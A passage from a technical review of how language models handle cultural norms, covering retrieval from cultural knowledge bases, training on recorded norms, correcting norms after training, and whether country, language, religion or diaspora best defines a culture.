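| Latin America | 42.0 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 57.6 | 62.0 |

Most of the average improvement came from telling the model who the person was, which requires no knowledge base. Retrieval added another 4.3 points (about 3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash). The gain is real, and large for India, but the absolute scores are low for questions with two possible answers. On the Latin American survey, the full system did about as well as random guessing. Seo and colleagues also didn't compare their system with always predicting the more common answer to each question, which could be a hard baseline to beat.

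Retrieving summaries of more people didn't help. GPT-4o mini averaged 60.8% with one summary, 62.0% with three and 60.7% with ten. In the tipping example, retrieving more entries brought in the right one, but each extra entry may also be one that doesn't apply.

### When the store almost certainly contains the answer

The gains are much larger when the questions come from the same material that the software searches. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, tested models on the culture of the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with its own language. They collected 2,029 encyclopedia entries and 1,693 entries from an education ministry archive. A model drafted multiple-choice questions from these entries, and 10,158 remained after experts in Hakka language and culture reviewed them.

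The team split its texts into passages of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) and retrieved the 30 most similar to each question. If the top three all scored above 70% similarity, the model received those. Otherwise, the system reranked the 30 passages and kept up to three that scored above 30%. The model could also open the full document if the passages weren't enough. The questions covered six kinds of task, from recalling facts to "creation". The table shows accuracy in per cent, without and with retrieval.

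| Model | Recall | "Creation" | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.3 → 92.1 | 83.3 → 85.7 | 80.5 → 90.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.8 → 93.9 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 81.0 → 90.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.6 → 96.7 | 82.8 → 85.8 | 82.3 → 92.5 |

The researchers conclude that retrieval does little for creative work. But the models didn't create anything in this test. They picked the proposal that experts had judged most innovative and culturally appropriate from a list, and they did this fairly well unaided. A simpler explanation is that general good sense was often enough to spot the best proposal, so Hakka facts had little to add. (The paper is also inconsistent about its set-up. One passage describes fine-tuning the models first and adding retrieval only to an older Llama model, so the exact figures call for some caution.)

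The Latin American study by Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, shows how much the form of the entries matters. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 60.2% of the questions correctly unaided, 93.4% with passages from the Wikipedia articles the questions were based on, and only 75.6% with triples extracted from those articles and written out as text. Plain triples like those in the tipping table therefore gave less than half the improvement that the passages did.

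A more elaborate system recovered most of the loss. It selected a connected part of the graph and used a trained network to convert it into a form the model could use, which raised accuracy to 89.7%. It beat the passages on food, by 93.0% to 87.4%, and needed less than a third as much text in the prompt. But the researchers had to train the network for one particular model, and they didn't test it with another. When they gave the extraction software hints based on the test questions, accuracy rose to 91.4%, which suggests that ordinary extraction had left out facts needed to answer the questions.

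### Where to search, and what stronger models gain

The software also has to decide where to look, because a real user's question doesn't come from a known article. Lee, Song and Kang tested this with Wikipedia in 13 languages and 5,081 BLEnD questions about 16 countries. Even when they searched only the Wikipedia in the culture's own language, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 51.9% on the cultures whose languages have the fewest digital resources, compared with 55.7% with no retrieval. These Wikipedias are often small, and a search for everyday customs can return pages that are only loosely related.

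The CORAL system lets a larger model choose up to three languages to search, score the results and decide whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it searches again with different languages or a rewritten query. One question required knowing that participants in a Korean ancestral rite bow twice. A search across all 13 languages found pages about first birthdays and the Chuseok festival, while CORAL found a Korean page that described the bowing.

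| Model that answers | No retrieval | Fixed search (range of three methods) | CORAL (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 63.5–63.9 | 67.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 64.8 | 64.3–64.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 64.2–65.6 | 68.6 |

Fixed search helped the weakest of these three models and slightly hurt the other two. Tonga and colleagues also found that smaller models gained most from CCKG's entries. Good entries can add less to a model that already knows more, and bad entries can do it more harm. CORAL helped all three models, although the larger model it uses to rewrite queries may have added some of its own knowledge. On questions based largely on Korean exams and teaching materials, searching all the languages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 59.0% to 70.1%, and CORAL raised it to 73.9%. Wikipedia probably covers this material better than it covers daily habits.

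There is less evidence on stronger models, and most of it concerns web search rather than cultural knowledge bases. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of general knowledge, search raised the scores of five leading models by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Chen and colleagues found similar gains on questions about local facts, but only for some models. But *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that search lowered accuracy by 11.8 points for GPT-5.5, which is one generation older than the current GPT-6.

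Riddles are unusually hard for search because they describe their answer indirectly, and the obvious keywords bring up other things. One from Kenya asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", and several models named the Uganda Railway, which is the Lunatic Express itself. Among the answers that search changed from right to wrong and that people then classified, 39% named the right kind of thing but not the correct one. So strong models can still gain from looking things up, but close matches still mislead them. No comparable test of a curated cultural knowledge base seems to exist yet for the newest models.

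### Missing, missed or misapplied

A wrong answer after a lookup can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy. If a person searching the store by hand can't find a suitable entry, it is missing and someone has to add it. If the entry exists but never reaches the prompt, the retriever missed it. If it reaches the prompt and the answer is still wrong, the model misapplied it. Few studies count the three separately, so it is hard to tell how much missing entries contribute to a low score.

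Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a case of a missing entry. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid over "coffee", which referred to the club Ethiopian Coffee. None of the texts retrieved from the store mentioned the club. Some versions of the system still answered correctly, perhaps because a general text about sport in Ethiopia steered the model away from foreign teams. A correct answer doesn't prove that the store contained the fact. Whole subjects can also be poorly covered. The Latin American study had 1,306 articles on music and 140 on crafts, and its researchers point out that Wikipedia underrepresents what people pass on by speech or practice.

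In the guide example, the retriever missed JP-2. One remedy is to have a model write a passage that answers the question, then search with that passage instead of the question. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) found that this worked better for most of the models tested. A generated passage about Japanese guides accepting tips from foreign visitors would probably resemble JP-2 more closely than the traveller's question does, because it would leave out the bars and restaurants.

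An example from the same study may involve misapplication. The researchers stored facts extracted from journal articles and tried keeping the text around each fact in case it gave useful context. For most models, the extra text was more confusing than helpful. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) also found that redundant norms in the prompt could make reasoning models' results unstable. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), models had to work out norms over several simulated encounters. Larger and smaller models in most families inferred the norms about equally well, so the researchers attribute the differences in performance to how well the models used the norms.

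The causes can also combine. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that a norm in the prompt can override what a model has learned about a country without erasing it. When the researchers blocked the norm's influence inside the model, it often gave the correct answer again. In the guide example, a model might have learned that some guides accept tips and still answer from JP-1 because the retriever added that entry to the prompt.

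### Knowing about a culture and writing as an insider

All the tests so far have fixed answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also turned ten of their questions into requests for stories, such as one about a guest who brings a suitable gift to a friend's house. Gemini wrote the stories for ten countries, either unaided, with entries from the store, or with web search. Nine people from each country rated the stories set there from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were, without knowing which method had produced each one.

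The method made no significant difference (p = .827). If the three methods were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 83% of the time. The study probably had enough raters, because the researchers calculated that 90 people would almost certainly be enough to reveal even a fairly modest effect. They conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from cultural fluency (the ability to write like someone who has lived in it), and that lookup mainly helps with facts.

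The distinction is sensible, but this experiment supports it only moderately. The store hadn't clearly improved scores on BLEnD, so its failure to improve the stories needs no special explanation. Search had improved those scores, but it sometimes led Gemini to summarise the subject instead of writing a story, and raters marked those answers down, perhaps as much for the missing story as for any lack of fluency. By contrast, Tonga and colleagues found that retrieved chains of actions made English stories more culturally relevant, although only two people rated each story.

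The sample stories about a family meal in Mexico illustrate the distinction better than the averages do. The two versions written with lookup mention more specific dishes and games than the unaided one, but all three stories are otherwise told in much the same way. Each has a Miguel and a Sofia, a warm older woman in charge of the food, and a lot of laughter.

More facts could even make a story sound less like an insider's. People rarely explain customs that everyone around them takes for granted. Someone from Osaka telling a friend about dinner would have no reason to mention that nobody left a tip. A model with JP-1 in its prompt might well mention it, and the detail would be true but would make the narrator sound like a visitor.

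## What changes when a model is trained on recorded norms?

A developer can also train a model on the entries beforehand. The model then answers the traveller in Osaka without a search, so no retriever can miss JP-2. The developer can fine-tune the answering model on examples based on the entries, reward it during training for answers that match them, or leave it unchanged and train a second model to state the norm that applies. Each method has raised small models' scores, but each also makes answers harder to trace to an entry and harder to correct.

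### Fine-tuning the model that answers

Entries are rarely in a form that suits training, so a larger model usually turns them into questions and answers. CultureBank did this with its TikTok entries. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to do without a curated knowledge base. It converts Wikipedia articles in several languages into vectors and looks for clusters of at least five articles, more than 80% of them in one language. An article on *jianghu*, a social and moral order in old China, mostly sits near other Chinese articles, while one on mathematics has close counterparts in other languages. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 50,000 training examples from such clusters.

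The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, after fine-tuning on different material.

| Training material | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.75 | 77.12 |
| CultureLLM (expanded survey answers) | 38.99 | 74.75 |
| CultureBank | 40.13 | 77.75 |
| C-Mining | 40.78 | 80.94 |

C-Mining's lead over CultureBank on CulturalBench-Hard, a test of true-or-false questions, is too small to mean much, but its lead on BLEnD is more convincing. So a store drawn from social media, like CultureBank, has no clear advantage as training material, though the experiment doesn't test a store that members of each culture have checked. The choice of articles mattered. Training on examples based on random Wikipedia articles lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's score on CulturalBench-Hard from 44.6% to 43.3%, while training on C-Mining's examples raised it to 47.0%. Zeng and colleagues estimate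 that finding suitable material among a million texts costs about $11 with their method, $1,750 with a language model and over $50,000 by hand.

*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* compares training a model on norms with putting them in the prompt. The researchers took 65 World Values Survey questions for each of 18 countries and had a model write a norm from the most common answer to each question. To create training data, they had the model reason about the questions with the norms in its instructions. They kept the reasoning that reached the majority's answer, removed the norms from the instructions and trained the model on the result. They then trained it further on pairs of right and wrong answers.

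Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its answers matched each country's majority answers. A reasoning model with 14 billion weights scored 65.6 unaided, 68.2 with norms in the prompt and 66.9 after training on them. Training gave only about half the gain that prompting did, but it made later prompts shorter.

In one example, most Americans surveyed said they would not like to have drug addicts as neighbours. When asked to answer as an American, the original model chose the tolerant option and gave compassion as its reason. The trained model cited American norms about health and safety and chose the majority's answer. The trained model predicted survey responses better, but its training had treated the minority's answer as a mistake.

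Training on several cultures at once may cause interference, because the right answer for one can be wrong for another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, built CultureManager to avoid this. For each culture, it trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. The same model, given a different prompt, acts as a router that chooses an adapter for each input. The router picked the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. GPT-4o turned web search results into about 1,000 training examples per culture, without human checks.

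On ten tasks, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic and spam in Turkish, CultureManager raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score across five cultures from 40 to 55 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The evidence that training on several cultures together causes interference between them is more mixed. With CultureLLM's data, one model trained on all five cultures averaged 50, while separate models for each culture averaged 48. With plain survey data, separate training did better. Pooling all of CultureManager's training data made it perform worse, perhaps because the examples mixed tasks as well as cultures.

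### Rewarding answers that match a norm

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. When a model is trained with a reward, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its rewards on the World Values Survey. The team selected questions on which the dominant answer differed between countries, then used GPT-4o to keep those closely tied to themes such as gender roles or family duties, which left 62. Software shortened each question to a concept, such as "work prioritization over leisure", and grouped the concepts into eight clusters by meaning. The team then combined each concept with each country's dominant answer to state a norm, and these statements form the norm pool.

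During training, software compares each question with the centres of the eight clusters. It discards the question if none is close enough, and otherwise takes the target country's norms $N$ from the nearest cluster. The model writes a group of answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and GPT-4o mini compares each with the norms. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } o_i \text{ contradicts any norm in } N,\\ +1 & \text{if } o_i \text{ supports at least one norm and contradicts none},\\ 0 & \text{if } o_i \text{ is unrelated or evasive.} \end{cases}$$

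What counts in training is how an answer compares with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model is learning Turkish norms and is asked whether work is the main part of life. The pool records that Turks agree that work should come first, even if it means less spare time. If two answers support this, one evades the question and one contradicts the norm, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1. $\hat{A}_i$ is then about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The evasive answer gets a neutral reward but still becomes less likely, because its reward is below the group's average.

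The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big)\right].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Clipping this ratio limits how much a single update can change the model. The last term penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from a reference version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The parameters $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ set how strict the clipping and the penalty are.

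Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, for nine countries, using 500 questions per country and no model answers. The table shows their results averaged across the countries. The cultural dimensions test measures distance from published national scores, so lower is better.

| Training | Match with World Values Survey | Distance on cultural dimensions | Content moderation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
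| None | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL beat fine-tuning on all three tests. The first result is the least surprising, since the norm pool came from the same survey as the test. The gain in content moderation is better evidence that the training carried over to a new task. One model for all nine countries did about as well as separate models, or better, so there was little sign of interference between countries in these tests.

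How the software chose the norms affected the scores for some countries. For Iraq, the match with the survey was 86.4 with norms from the nearest cluster, 82.8 with the whole pool and 72.3 with the five individually closest norms. For the United States, the three scores were within a point of one another. The reward was also fairly noisy. The researchers labelled 101 answers by hand against Chinese norms, and GPT-4o mini agreed with them 81% of the time.

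A more recent system rewards behaviour in specific situations. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) turned 1,629 norms from existing collections into scenarios that hint at a norm without stating it. They had several models respond, scored the responses with GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained a small reward model to predict which of two responses would score higher. In one scenario, colleagues in Germany give someone a leaving present. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general-purpose reward models preferred a polite response that put off opening it.

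Training with the wrong reward could make a model much worse. Training Qwen3-4B with a general-purpose reward model lowered its score on CultureForest, a test from outside the project, from 56.2 to 24.0. Training with CRISP's reward instead raised the score to 57.6, or to 60.3 with an added reward for identifying the relevant norm. Qwen3-8B gained essentially nothing on this test. In scenarios where a model had identified the norm clearly before training, CRISP's reward alone made its answers worse.

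### Training a second model to state the norm

NORMCRAFT, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from CultureManager's), uses a second model, the norm generator, which reads the user's message and writes up to three statements about relevant customs. The answering model receives these statements along with the message. If someone asks for sunscreen advice in a place where people are expected to dress modestly, the statements can prompt the answering model to mention clothing.

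The training set started from 610 norms, called seeds, which came from NormAd and CultureAtlas and covered 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned seeds into three kinds of scenarios. If JP-1 were a seed, a diner in Osaka might be wondering whether to leave some coins (the prospective view), might have paid the exact bill and left (adherence), or might have left coins on the table (violation). The generator has to produce the same norm each time, so it learns to distinguish what people expect from what someone did. The final set had 340 prospective, 340 adherence and 610 violation examples. The extra violation examples came from seeds without the other two views.

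The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, each with a reference norm. GPT-5.6 Luna counted the claims about norms in each answer, $n_i$, and how many of them matched the reference, $m_i$. Over $N$ answers,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : m_i \geq 1\}}{N}, \qquad \text{Faithfulness} = \frac{f_1 + \dots + f_N}{N}.$$

Here $f_i$ is $m_i / n_i$, or 0 if the answer makes no claims about norms. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one matching claim, and faithfulness is the average share of claims that match. Qwen3.5-4B generated all the answers, and the scores are percentages.

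| Help for the answering model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Retrieved norms, keyword search | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Retrieved norms, vector search | 49.1 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuning the answering model itself | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Norms from an untrained 9B model | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Norms from the same model, shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Norms from the trained 9B model (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8 | 53.2 |
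| Norms from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

NORMCRAFT raised coverage by 24.4 points, but 20.3 of those came from having an untrained generator write down norms. Training the generator added only 4.1 points, and its advantage over an untrained generator shown three examples was 2.7 points. The 20.3 points are a generous estimate of what stating the norm achieves, because the generator was more than twice the size of the answering model, and for most questions its instructions revealed that the behaviour described broke a norm. The answering model did not get this hint when it worked alone.

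Human raters did not confirm NORMCRAFT's advantage over the generator with three examples. Two annotators scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. The generator with three examples scored slightly higher than NORMCRAFT, with coverage of 75% against 73% and faithfulness of 47.6% against 45.8%. The 95% interval for NORMCRAFT's difference in coverage runs from 14 points worse to 10 points better, so the sample is too small to say which is better. But NORMCRAFT's 22-point lead over the generator with no help is clear, with an interval from 9 to 35 points.

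Retrieval did poorly, but the software searched only 2,016 statements taken from the generator's training examples, and these probably contained nothing suitable for many of the questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well lookup would work with a good store. The comparison does suggest that a model can write useful norms where a small store has no entry.

Results on other tests were more mixed. On questions based on CultureBank, NORMCRAFT barely changed coverage (81.3% to 81.6%) but raised faithfulness from 17.2% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning the answering model raised faithfulness further, to 34.9%, but lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 94.0% to 83.5%, mainly because it stopped answering in the required format. NORMCRAFT, which leaves the answering model unchanged, avoided this problem and raised accuracy to 97.7%.

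### Correcting or withdrawing a norm after training

If an editor corrected JP-1 because tipping had become normal in Osaka, a developer who had trained a model on the old entry would have to find and rewrite every example based on it, retrain the model and check the result. Retraining can be quick; NORMCRAFT's generator, for example, took about 37 minutes to train on one GPU. Checking whether the correction worked is harder, because the model may also have learned the old custom from its original training text, which the new examples don't remove.

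Some training methods leave more to inspect than others. NORMCRAFT's statements are readable, so a user can dispute one before acting on the answer. But the generator writes new statements each time, with no source or database row to correct. CultureRL keeps its norms in a list, which shows what the researchers rewarded. The list doesn't show what the model learned from the judge, which was wrong about one time in five. If each culture has its own adapter, a developer could switch off everything the model had learned for one culture without affecting the others, but could not remove a single custom this way.

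Correcting or deleting an entry in a store changes future lookups, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on that entry. Zhang and colleagues found that 19 of their 1,290 training targets still contained references to "the seed", left over from how they made the data. In a store, someone could find these with a text search and fix them in minutes, but the generator has already trained on them. Withdrawing an entry, for example because the people it describes consider it a stereotype, raises the same problem. None of the training studies above tested whether a norm could be removed from a model after training.

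Training can also make a model less likely to accept a correction in its prompt. *The Culture Within* fine-tuned three models to ignore false norms stated in the prompt. When answering freely, the models were right in 16–43% of such cases before this training and 85–93% afterwards, even for countries missing from the training examples. They did only slightly worse when the stated norm was true. This helps protect against bad entries. But if a custom changed after training, the corrected entry would contradict what the model had learned, much as a false one would. The experiment did not include customs that had changed, so it is unclear how much of a problem this would be.

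The model may not update its beliefs from watching how people behave either. In *NormGym* (2026), simulated agents could learn norms from others' behavior and from which actions were punished. Agents barely revised their beliefs after seeing others break a norm, whether or not they had been fine-tuned.

Further training can also accidentally weaken a model's cultural knowledge. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on two language tasks unrelated to culture. The model's scores on cultural tests hardly changed at a low learning rate, which makes each update small, but fell at a rate five times higher. They fell sooner when the researchers updated the parts of the model most involved in cultural questions. A developer can avoid this loss with careful settings, but has to retest cultural knowledge after each round of training.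 Training doesn't change entries kept in a separate store.

### Do the strongest models still need a store?

The gains from training tend to shrink as models get larger. NORMCRAFT's statements raised coverage by 36.4 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, and by 13.5 points for the one with 27 billion. On the multiple-choice test, the larger model scored 99.3% without the statements and 98.9% with them. Training the generator also mattered less at larger sizes. On SafeWorld, training a 27B generator lowered its coverage from 80.5% to 78.1% but raised its faithfulness from 52.1% to 55.0%.

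Using a larger model doesn't help equally with every culture. CultureManager repeated part of its experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. On the Arabic tasks, the larger model scored 65.1 alone and 67.6 after cultural training, so the training added little. On the Bengali tasks, it scored 33.0 alone, worse than the 8B model, and 50.7 after training. If this pattern holds for newer models, added cultural material will remain useful longest for cultures with the least ordinary training text. Builders have also had the most trouble finding material for those cultures and people to check it.

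The Claude Opus 5.5 result is the most informative one for the newest models. Without training on the seeds or access to a store, Opus wrote norms that produced higher coverage than those of the trained 9B generator. Its faithfulness was lower, but this partly depends on how complete the references are, since mentioning a real custom that the reference left out counted against Opus. For a model this strong, a store of widely known norms probably adds little information, and a stronger reason to keep one is that people can trace and correct what the model uses.

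About one in six answers still missed the reference norm when Opus wrote the guidance. In some of these cases, the guidance may have lacked the correct norm, which a good entry could have supplied. In others, the guidance may have stated the norm correctly but the 4B model didn't follow it, so an entry with the same content might not have helped. The published scores don't separate these two kinds of failure.

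## What counts as one culture, and who belongs to it?

JP-1, the entry on tipping in Japanese restaurants, has a field for the place but none for the people. This hardly matters for tipping, because the norm depends on where the restaurant is. Waiters in Chicago expect a tip from a Japanese tourist as much as from anyone else. But a family that moves from Osaka to São Paulo may keep its mourning customs for generations while its neighbours follow different ones. An entry on mourning therefore has to name a group of people, and someone has to decide who belongs to it.

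Builders of cultural knowledge bases usually label a culture by country. CCKG, for example, treats each of its five countries as one culture. Country is often the best single label available, but it can be wrong for millions of people.

### What researchers use in place of a definition

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on measurable proxies for it. Demographic proxies group people by traits such as country, language, religion or age, while semantic proxies pick out a subject, such as food or etiquette. A study of Indonesian festivals uses one of each. For demographic proxies, 37 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. According to the survey, the choice of proxy tends to follow Western debates about diversity, so caste rarely appears.

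The range of proxies for culture has hardly widened since. A later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy, 22.2% used a country or region, and only 5% used anything else. The two surveys counted differently, so the figures don't show a shift towards language. Coverage of places is also uneven. Among papers that compared at most ten places, about half included the United States and India, while 70 of the 79 places appeared five times or fewer.

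Language is a popular way to identify a user's culture, partly because every prompt is written in one. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes that a single culture can also use several languages. Yet *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language of a prompt can significantly steer a model towards the opinions of a particular country. If a model takes Spanish as a sign of Spain, it will apply Spain's norms to the patient in Buenos Aires.

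Using countries as a proxy for cultures has its own problems. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and marked six as treating nations as cultures. One of them, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Six is probably an undercount, because they didn't mark NormAd, whose etiquette stories cover 75 countries.

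### How much do norms vary inside a country?

Indonesia has 38 provinces and more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups. For *IndoCulture* (2024), Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues recruited two long-term residents in each of eleven provinces to write multiple-choice questions about local life. One question asks which blade a groom in Aceh wears with traditional dress. The wrong options had to be plausible, and some could be the right answer in another province.

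After cross-checks and editing, 2,429 questions remained, and the team classed 76% of them as specific to one province. The share ranged from 58% in West Java to 90% in South Sulawesi. These results show that local people can easily find customs that a single Indonesian entry would get wrong, which may partly explain why CCKG's Indonesian graph helped so little on these questions. The shares don't measure how much of Indonesian life varies by province, since the team had asked for local material.

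GPT-4, then a leading model, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly when the prompt named no place, 71.8% when it named Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. Naming the province therefore helped more than naming the country, but it couldn't make up for missing knowledge. Even with the province named, GPT-4 scored 63% on questions specific to East Java, compared with 89% on those specific to Bali.

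An example with invented numbers shows how a majority norm can mislead. Suppose a country has 10 million adults in three regions, and a survey asks whether wedding guests should give money or household goods.

| Region | Adults (millions) | Share who say money | Misdescribed by one national entry (millions) | Misdescribed by regional entries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
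| Centre | 3 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| South | 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole country | 10 | 66% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Nationally, 66% say money, so an editor might reasonably record money as the norm, but that entry would misdescribe three-quarters of Southerners. Regional entries would reduce the number of people misdescribed by a million, all in the South. A national entry with an exception for the South would work just as well as three regional entries, because the entries for the North and Centre would repeat the national one. Either way, 2.4 million people would still disagree with the entry that applies to their region.

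Economists have a measure for this, borrowed from population genetics. For a yes-or-no question, it is

$$F = \frac{\sum_g w_g (p_g - p)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $p_g$ is the share of that group who say yes, and $p$ is the share in the whole population. $F$ is 0 if all groups answer alike and 1 if knowing someone's group tells you their answer. In the wedding example it is about 0.20. Four-fifths of the variation is between people in the same region, even though the South's majority holds the opposite view from everyone else's.

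In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) used World Values Survey data for 76 countries and found that only about 1–2% of the variation in norms and values within a country was between its ethnic groups. The share between countries was about five times larger, which still leaves most of the variation among people of the same country. But ethnic identity did help to predict answers to 43% of questions on average, from 17% in Latin America to 67% in South Asia.

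Even 2% can matter when opinion is closely divided. Suppose a country has two equally large groups. If the country splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, an $F$ of 0.02 means that about 57% of one group and 43% of the other say yes, so the two groups have opposite majorities. If 90% of the country says yes, the same $F$ means roughly 94% and 86%, and one entry serves both groups. Editors should therefore worry most about subgroups when the national majority is narrow.

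In *Nationology*, Welzel (2021) defends the nation as a unit of culture, arguing that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are irrelevant. Averaging people's answers by town or region cancels out random noise, and nations then account for most of the variation that remains. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain very little more.

Careless survey answers do inflate the variation within every group, but averaging also removes real disagreement. In the wedding example, it would reduce the South to a single figure of 25% and hide the half a million Southerners who do expect money. The two sets of results are compatible because country can be the most informative of the usual labels and still be a poor guide to a particular person.

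A person's culture is also more informative on some subjects than on others. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) analysed answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries. Religious values, sexuality and beliefs about outsiders varied considerably across cultures, while economic values and views of science varied less.

### Religion, generation, diaspora and self-identification

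The best recent comparison of country with other labels is *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models. It scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries matched each model's answers. Country alone explained 7–28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social factors combined, including religion, education, income and generation. Country and social factors together explained 28–43%, so each explains some variation that the other does not.

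Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ only because of things like their populations' wealth and education. When they reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, the gaps between countries barely shrank. But on 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. The study also measures how similar people are to models, which is only indirect evidence of how much people differ from one another.

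Religion produced the largest gap of any single social factor, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.090. An entry on fasting or burial would probably benefit from a field for religion as well as country, because religions cross borders and divide countries.

The pattern for generations was less clear. On average the models were furthest from the youngest and oldest respondents, but individual models differed. Everyday norms have also generally become more permissive, according to *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, so an undated entry may describe the previous generation's norms better than today's.

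To cover diasporas, a knowledge base needs separate fields for where people are and which group's customs they follow. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise a benchmark that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which ignores Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. At a Lebanese family's wedding in Montreal, Lebanese customs might govern the ceremony while local ones govern the tip for the caterers, so entries for both would apply.

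Self-identification avoids having an editor or official rule on who belongs. Models already respond to it strongly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), stating a country had a large effect on the answers of all three models tested. But someone who says "I'm Indonesian" has told the software which entries to fetch and nothing about whether they follow them. (People can also belong to a group and reject its norms, which raises the separate question of whether a model should go along with the entry.)

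The label may not even bring up accurate information about the group. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites earlier research in which people broadly agreed about national characters, but their ratings didn't match the populations' average traits. A model trained on what people write could easily learn a country's reputation instead of its norms.

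### The objection that cultures have no edges

Many anthropologists would say that better labels don't fix the problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues trace the objection to Franz Boas, who argued in the early twentieth century against describing a culture as a list of traits. Lila Abu-Lughod later criticised the idea that cultures are coherent and bounded, because it hides conflict and change within them. Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson argued that nation states are political creations, shaped by colonisation and movement across borders, and so are not natural cultural units. On this view, replacing "the country" with "the South" in the wedding example still assumes a coherent, bounded culture, only a smaller one.

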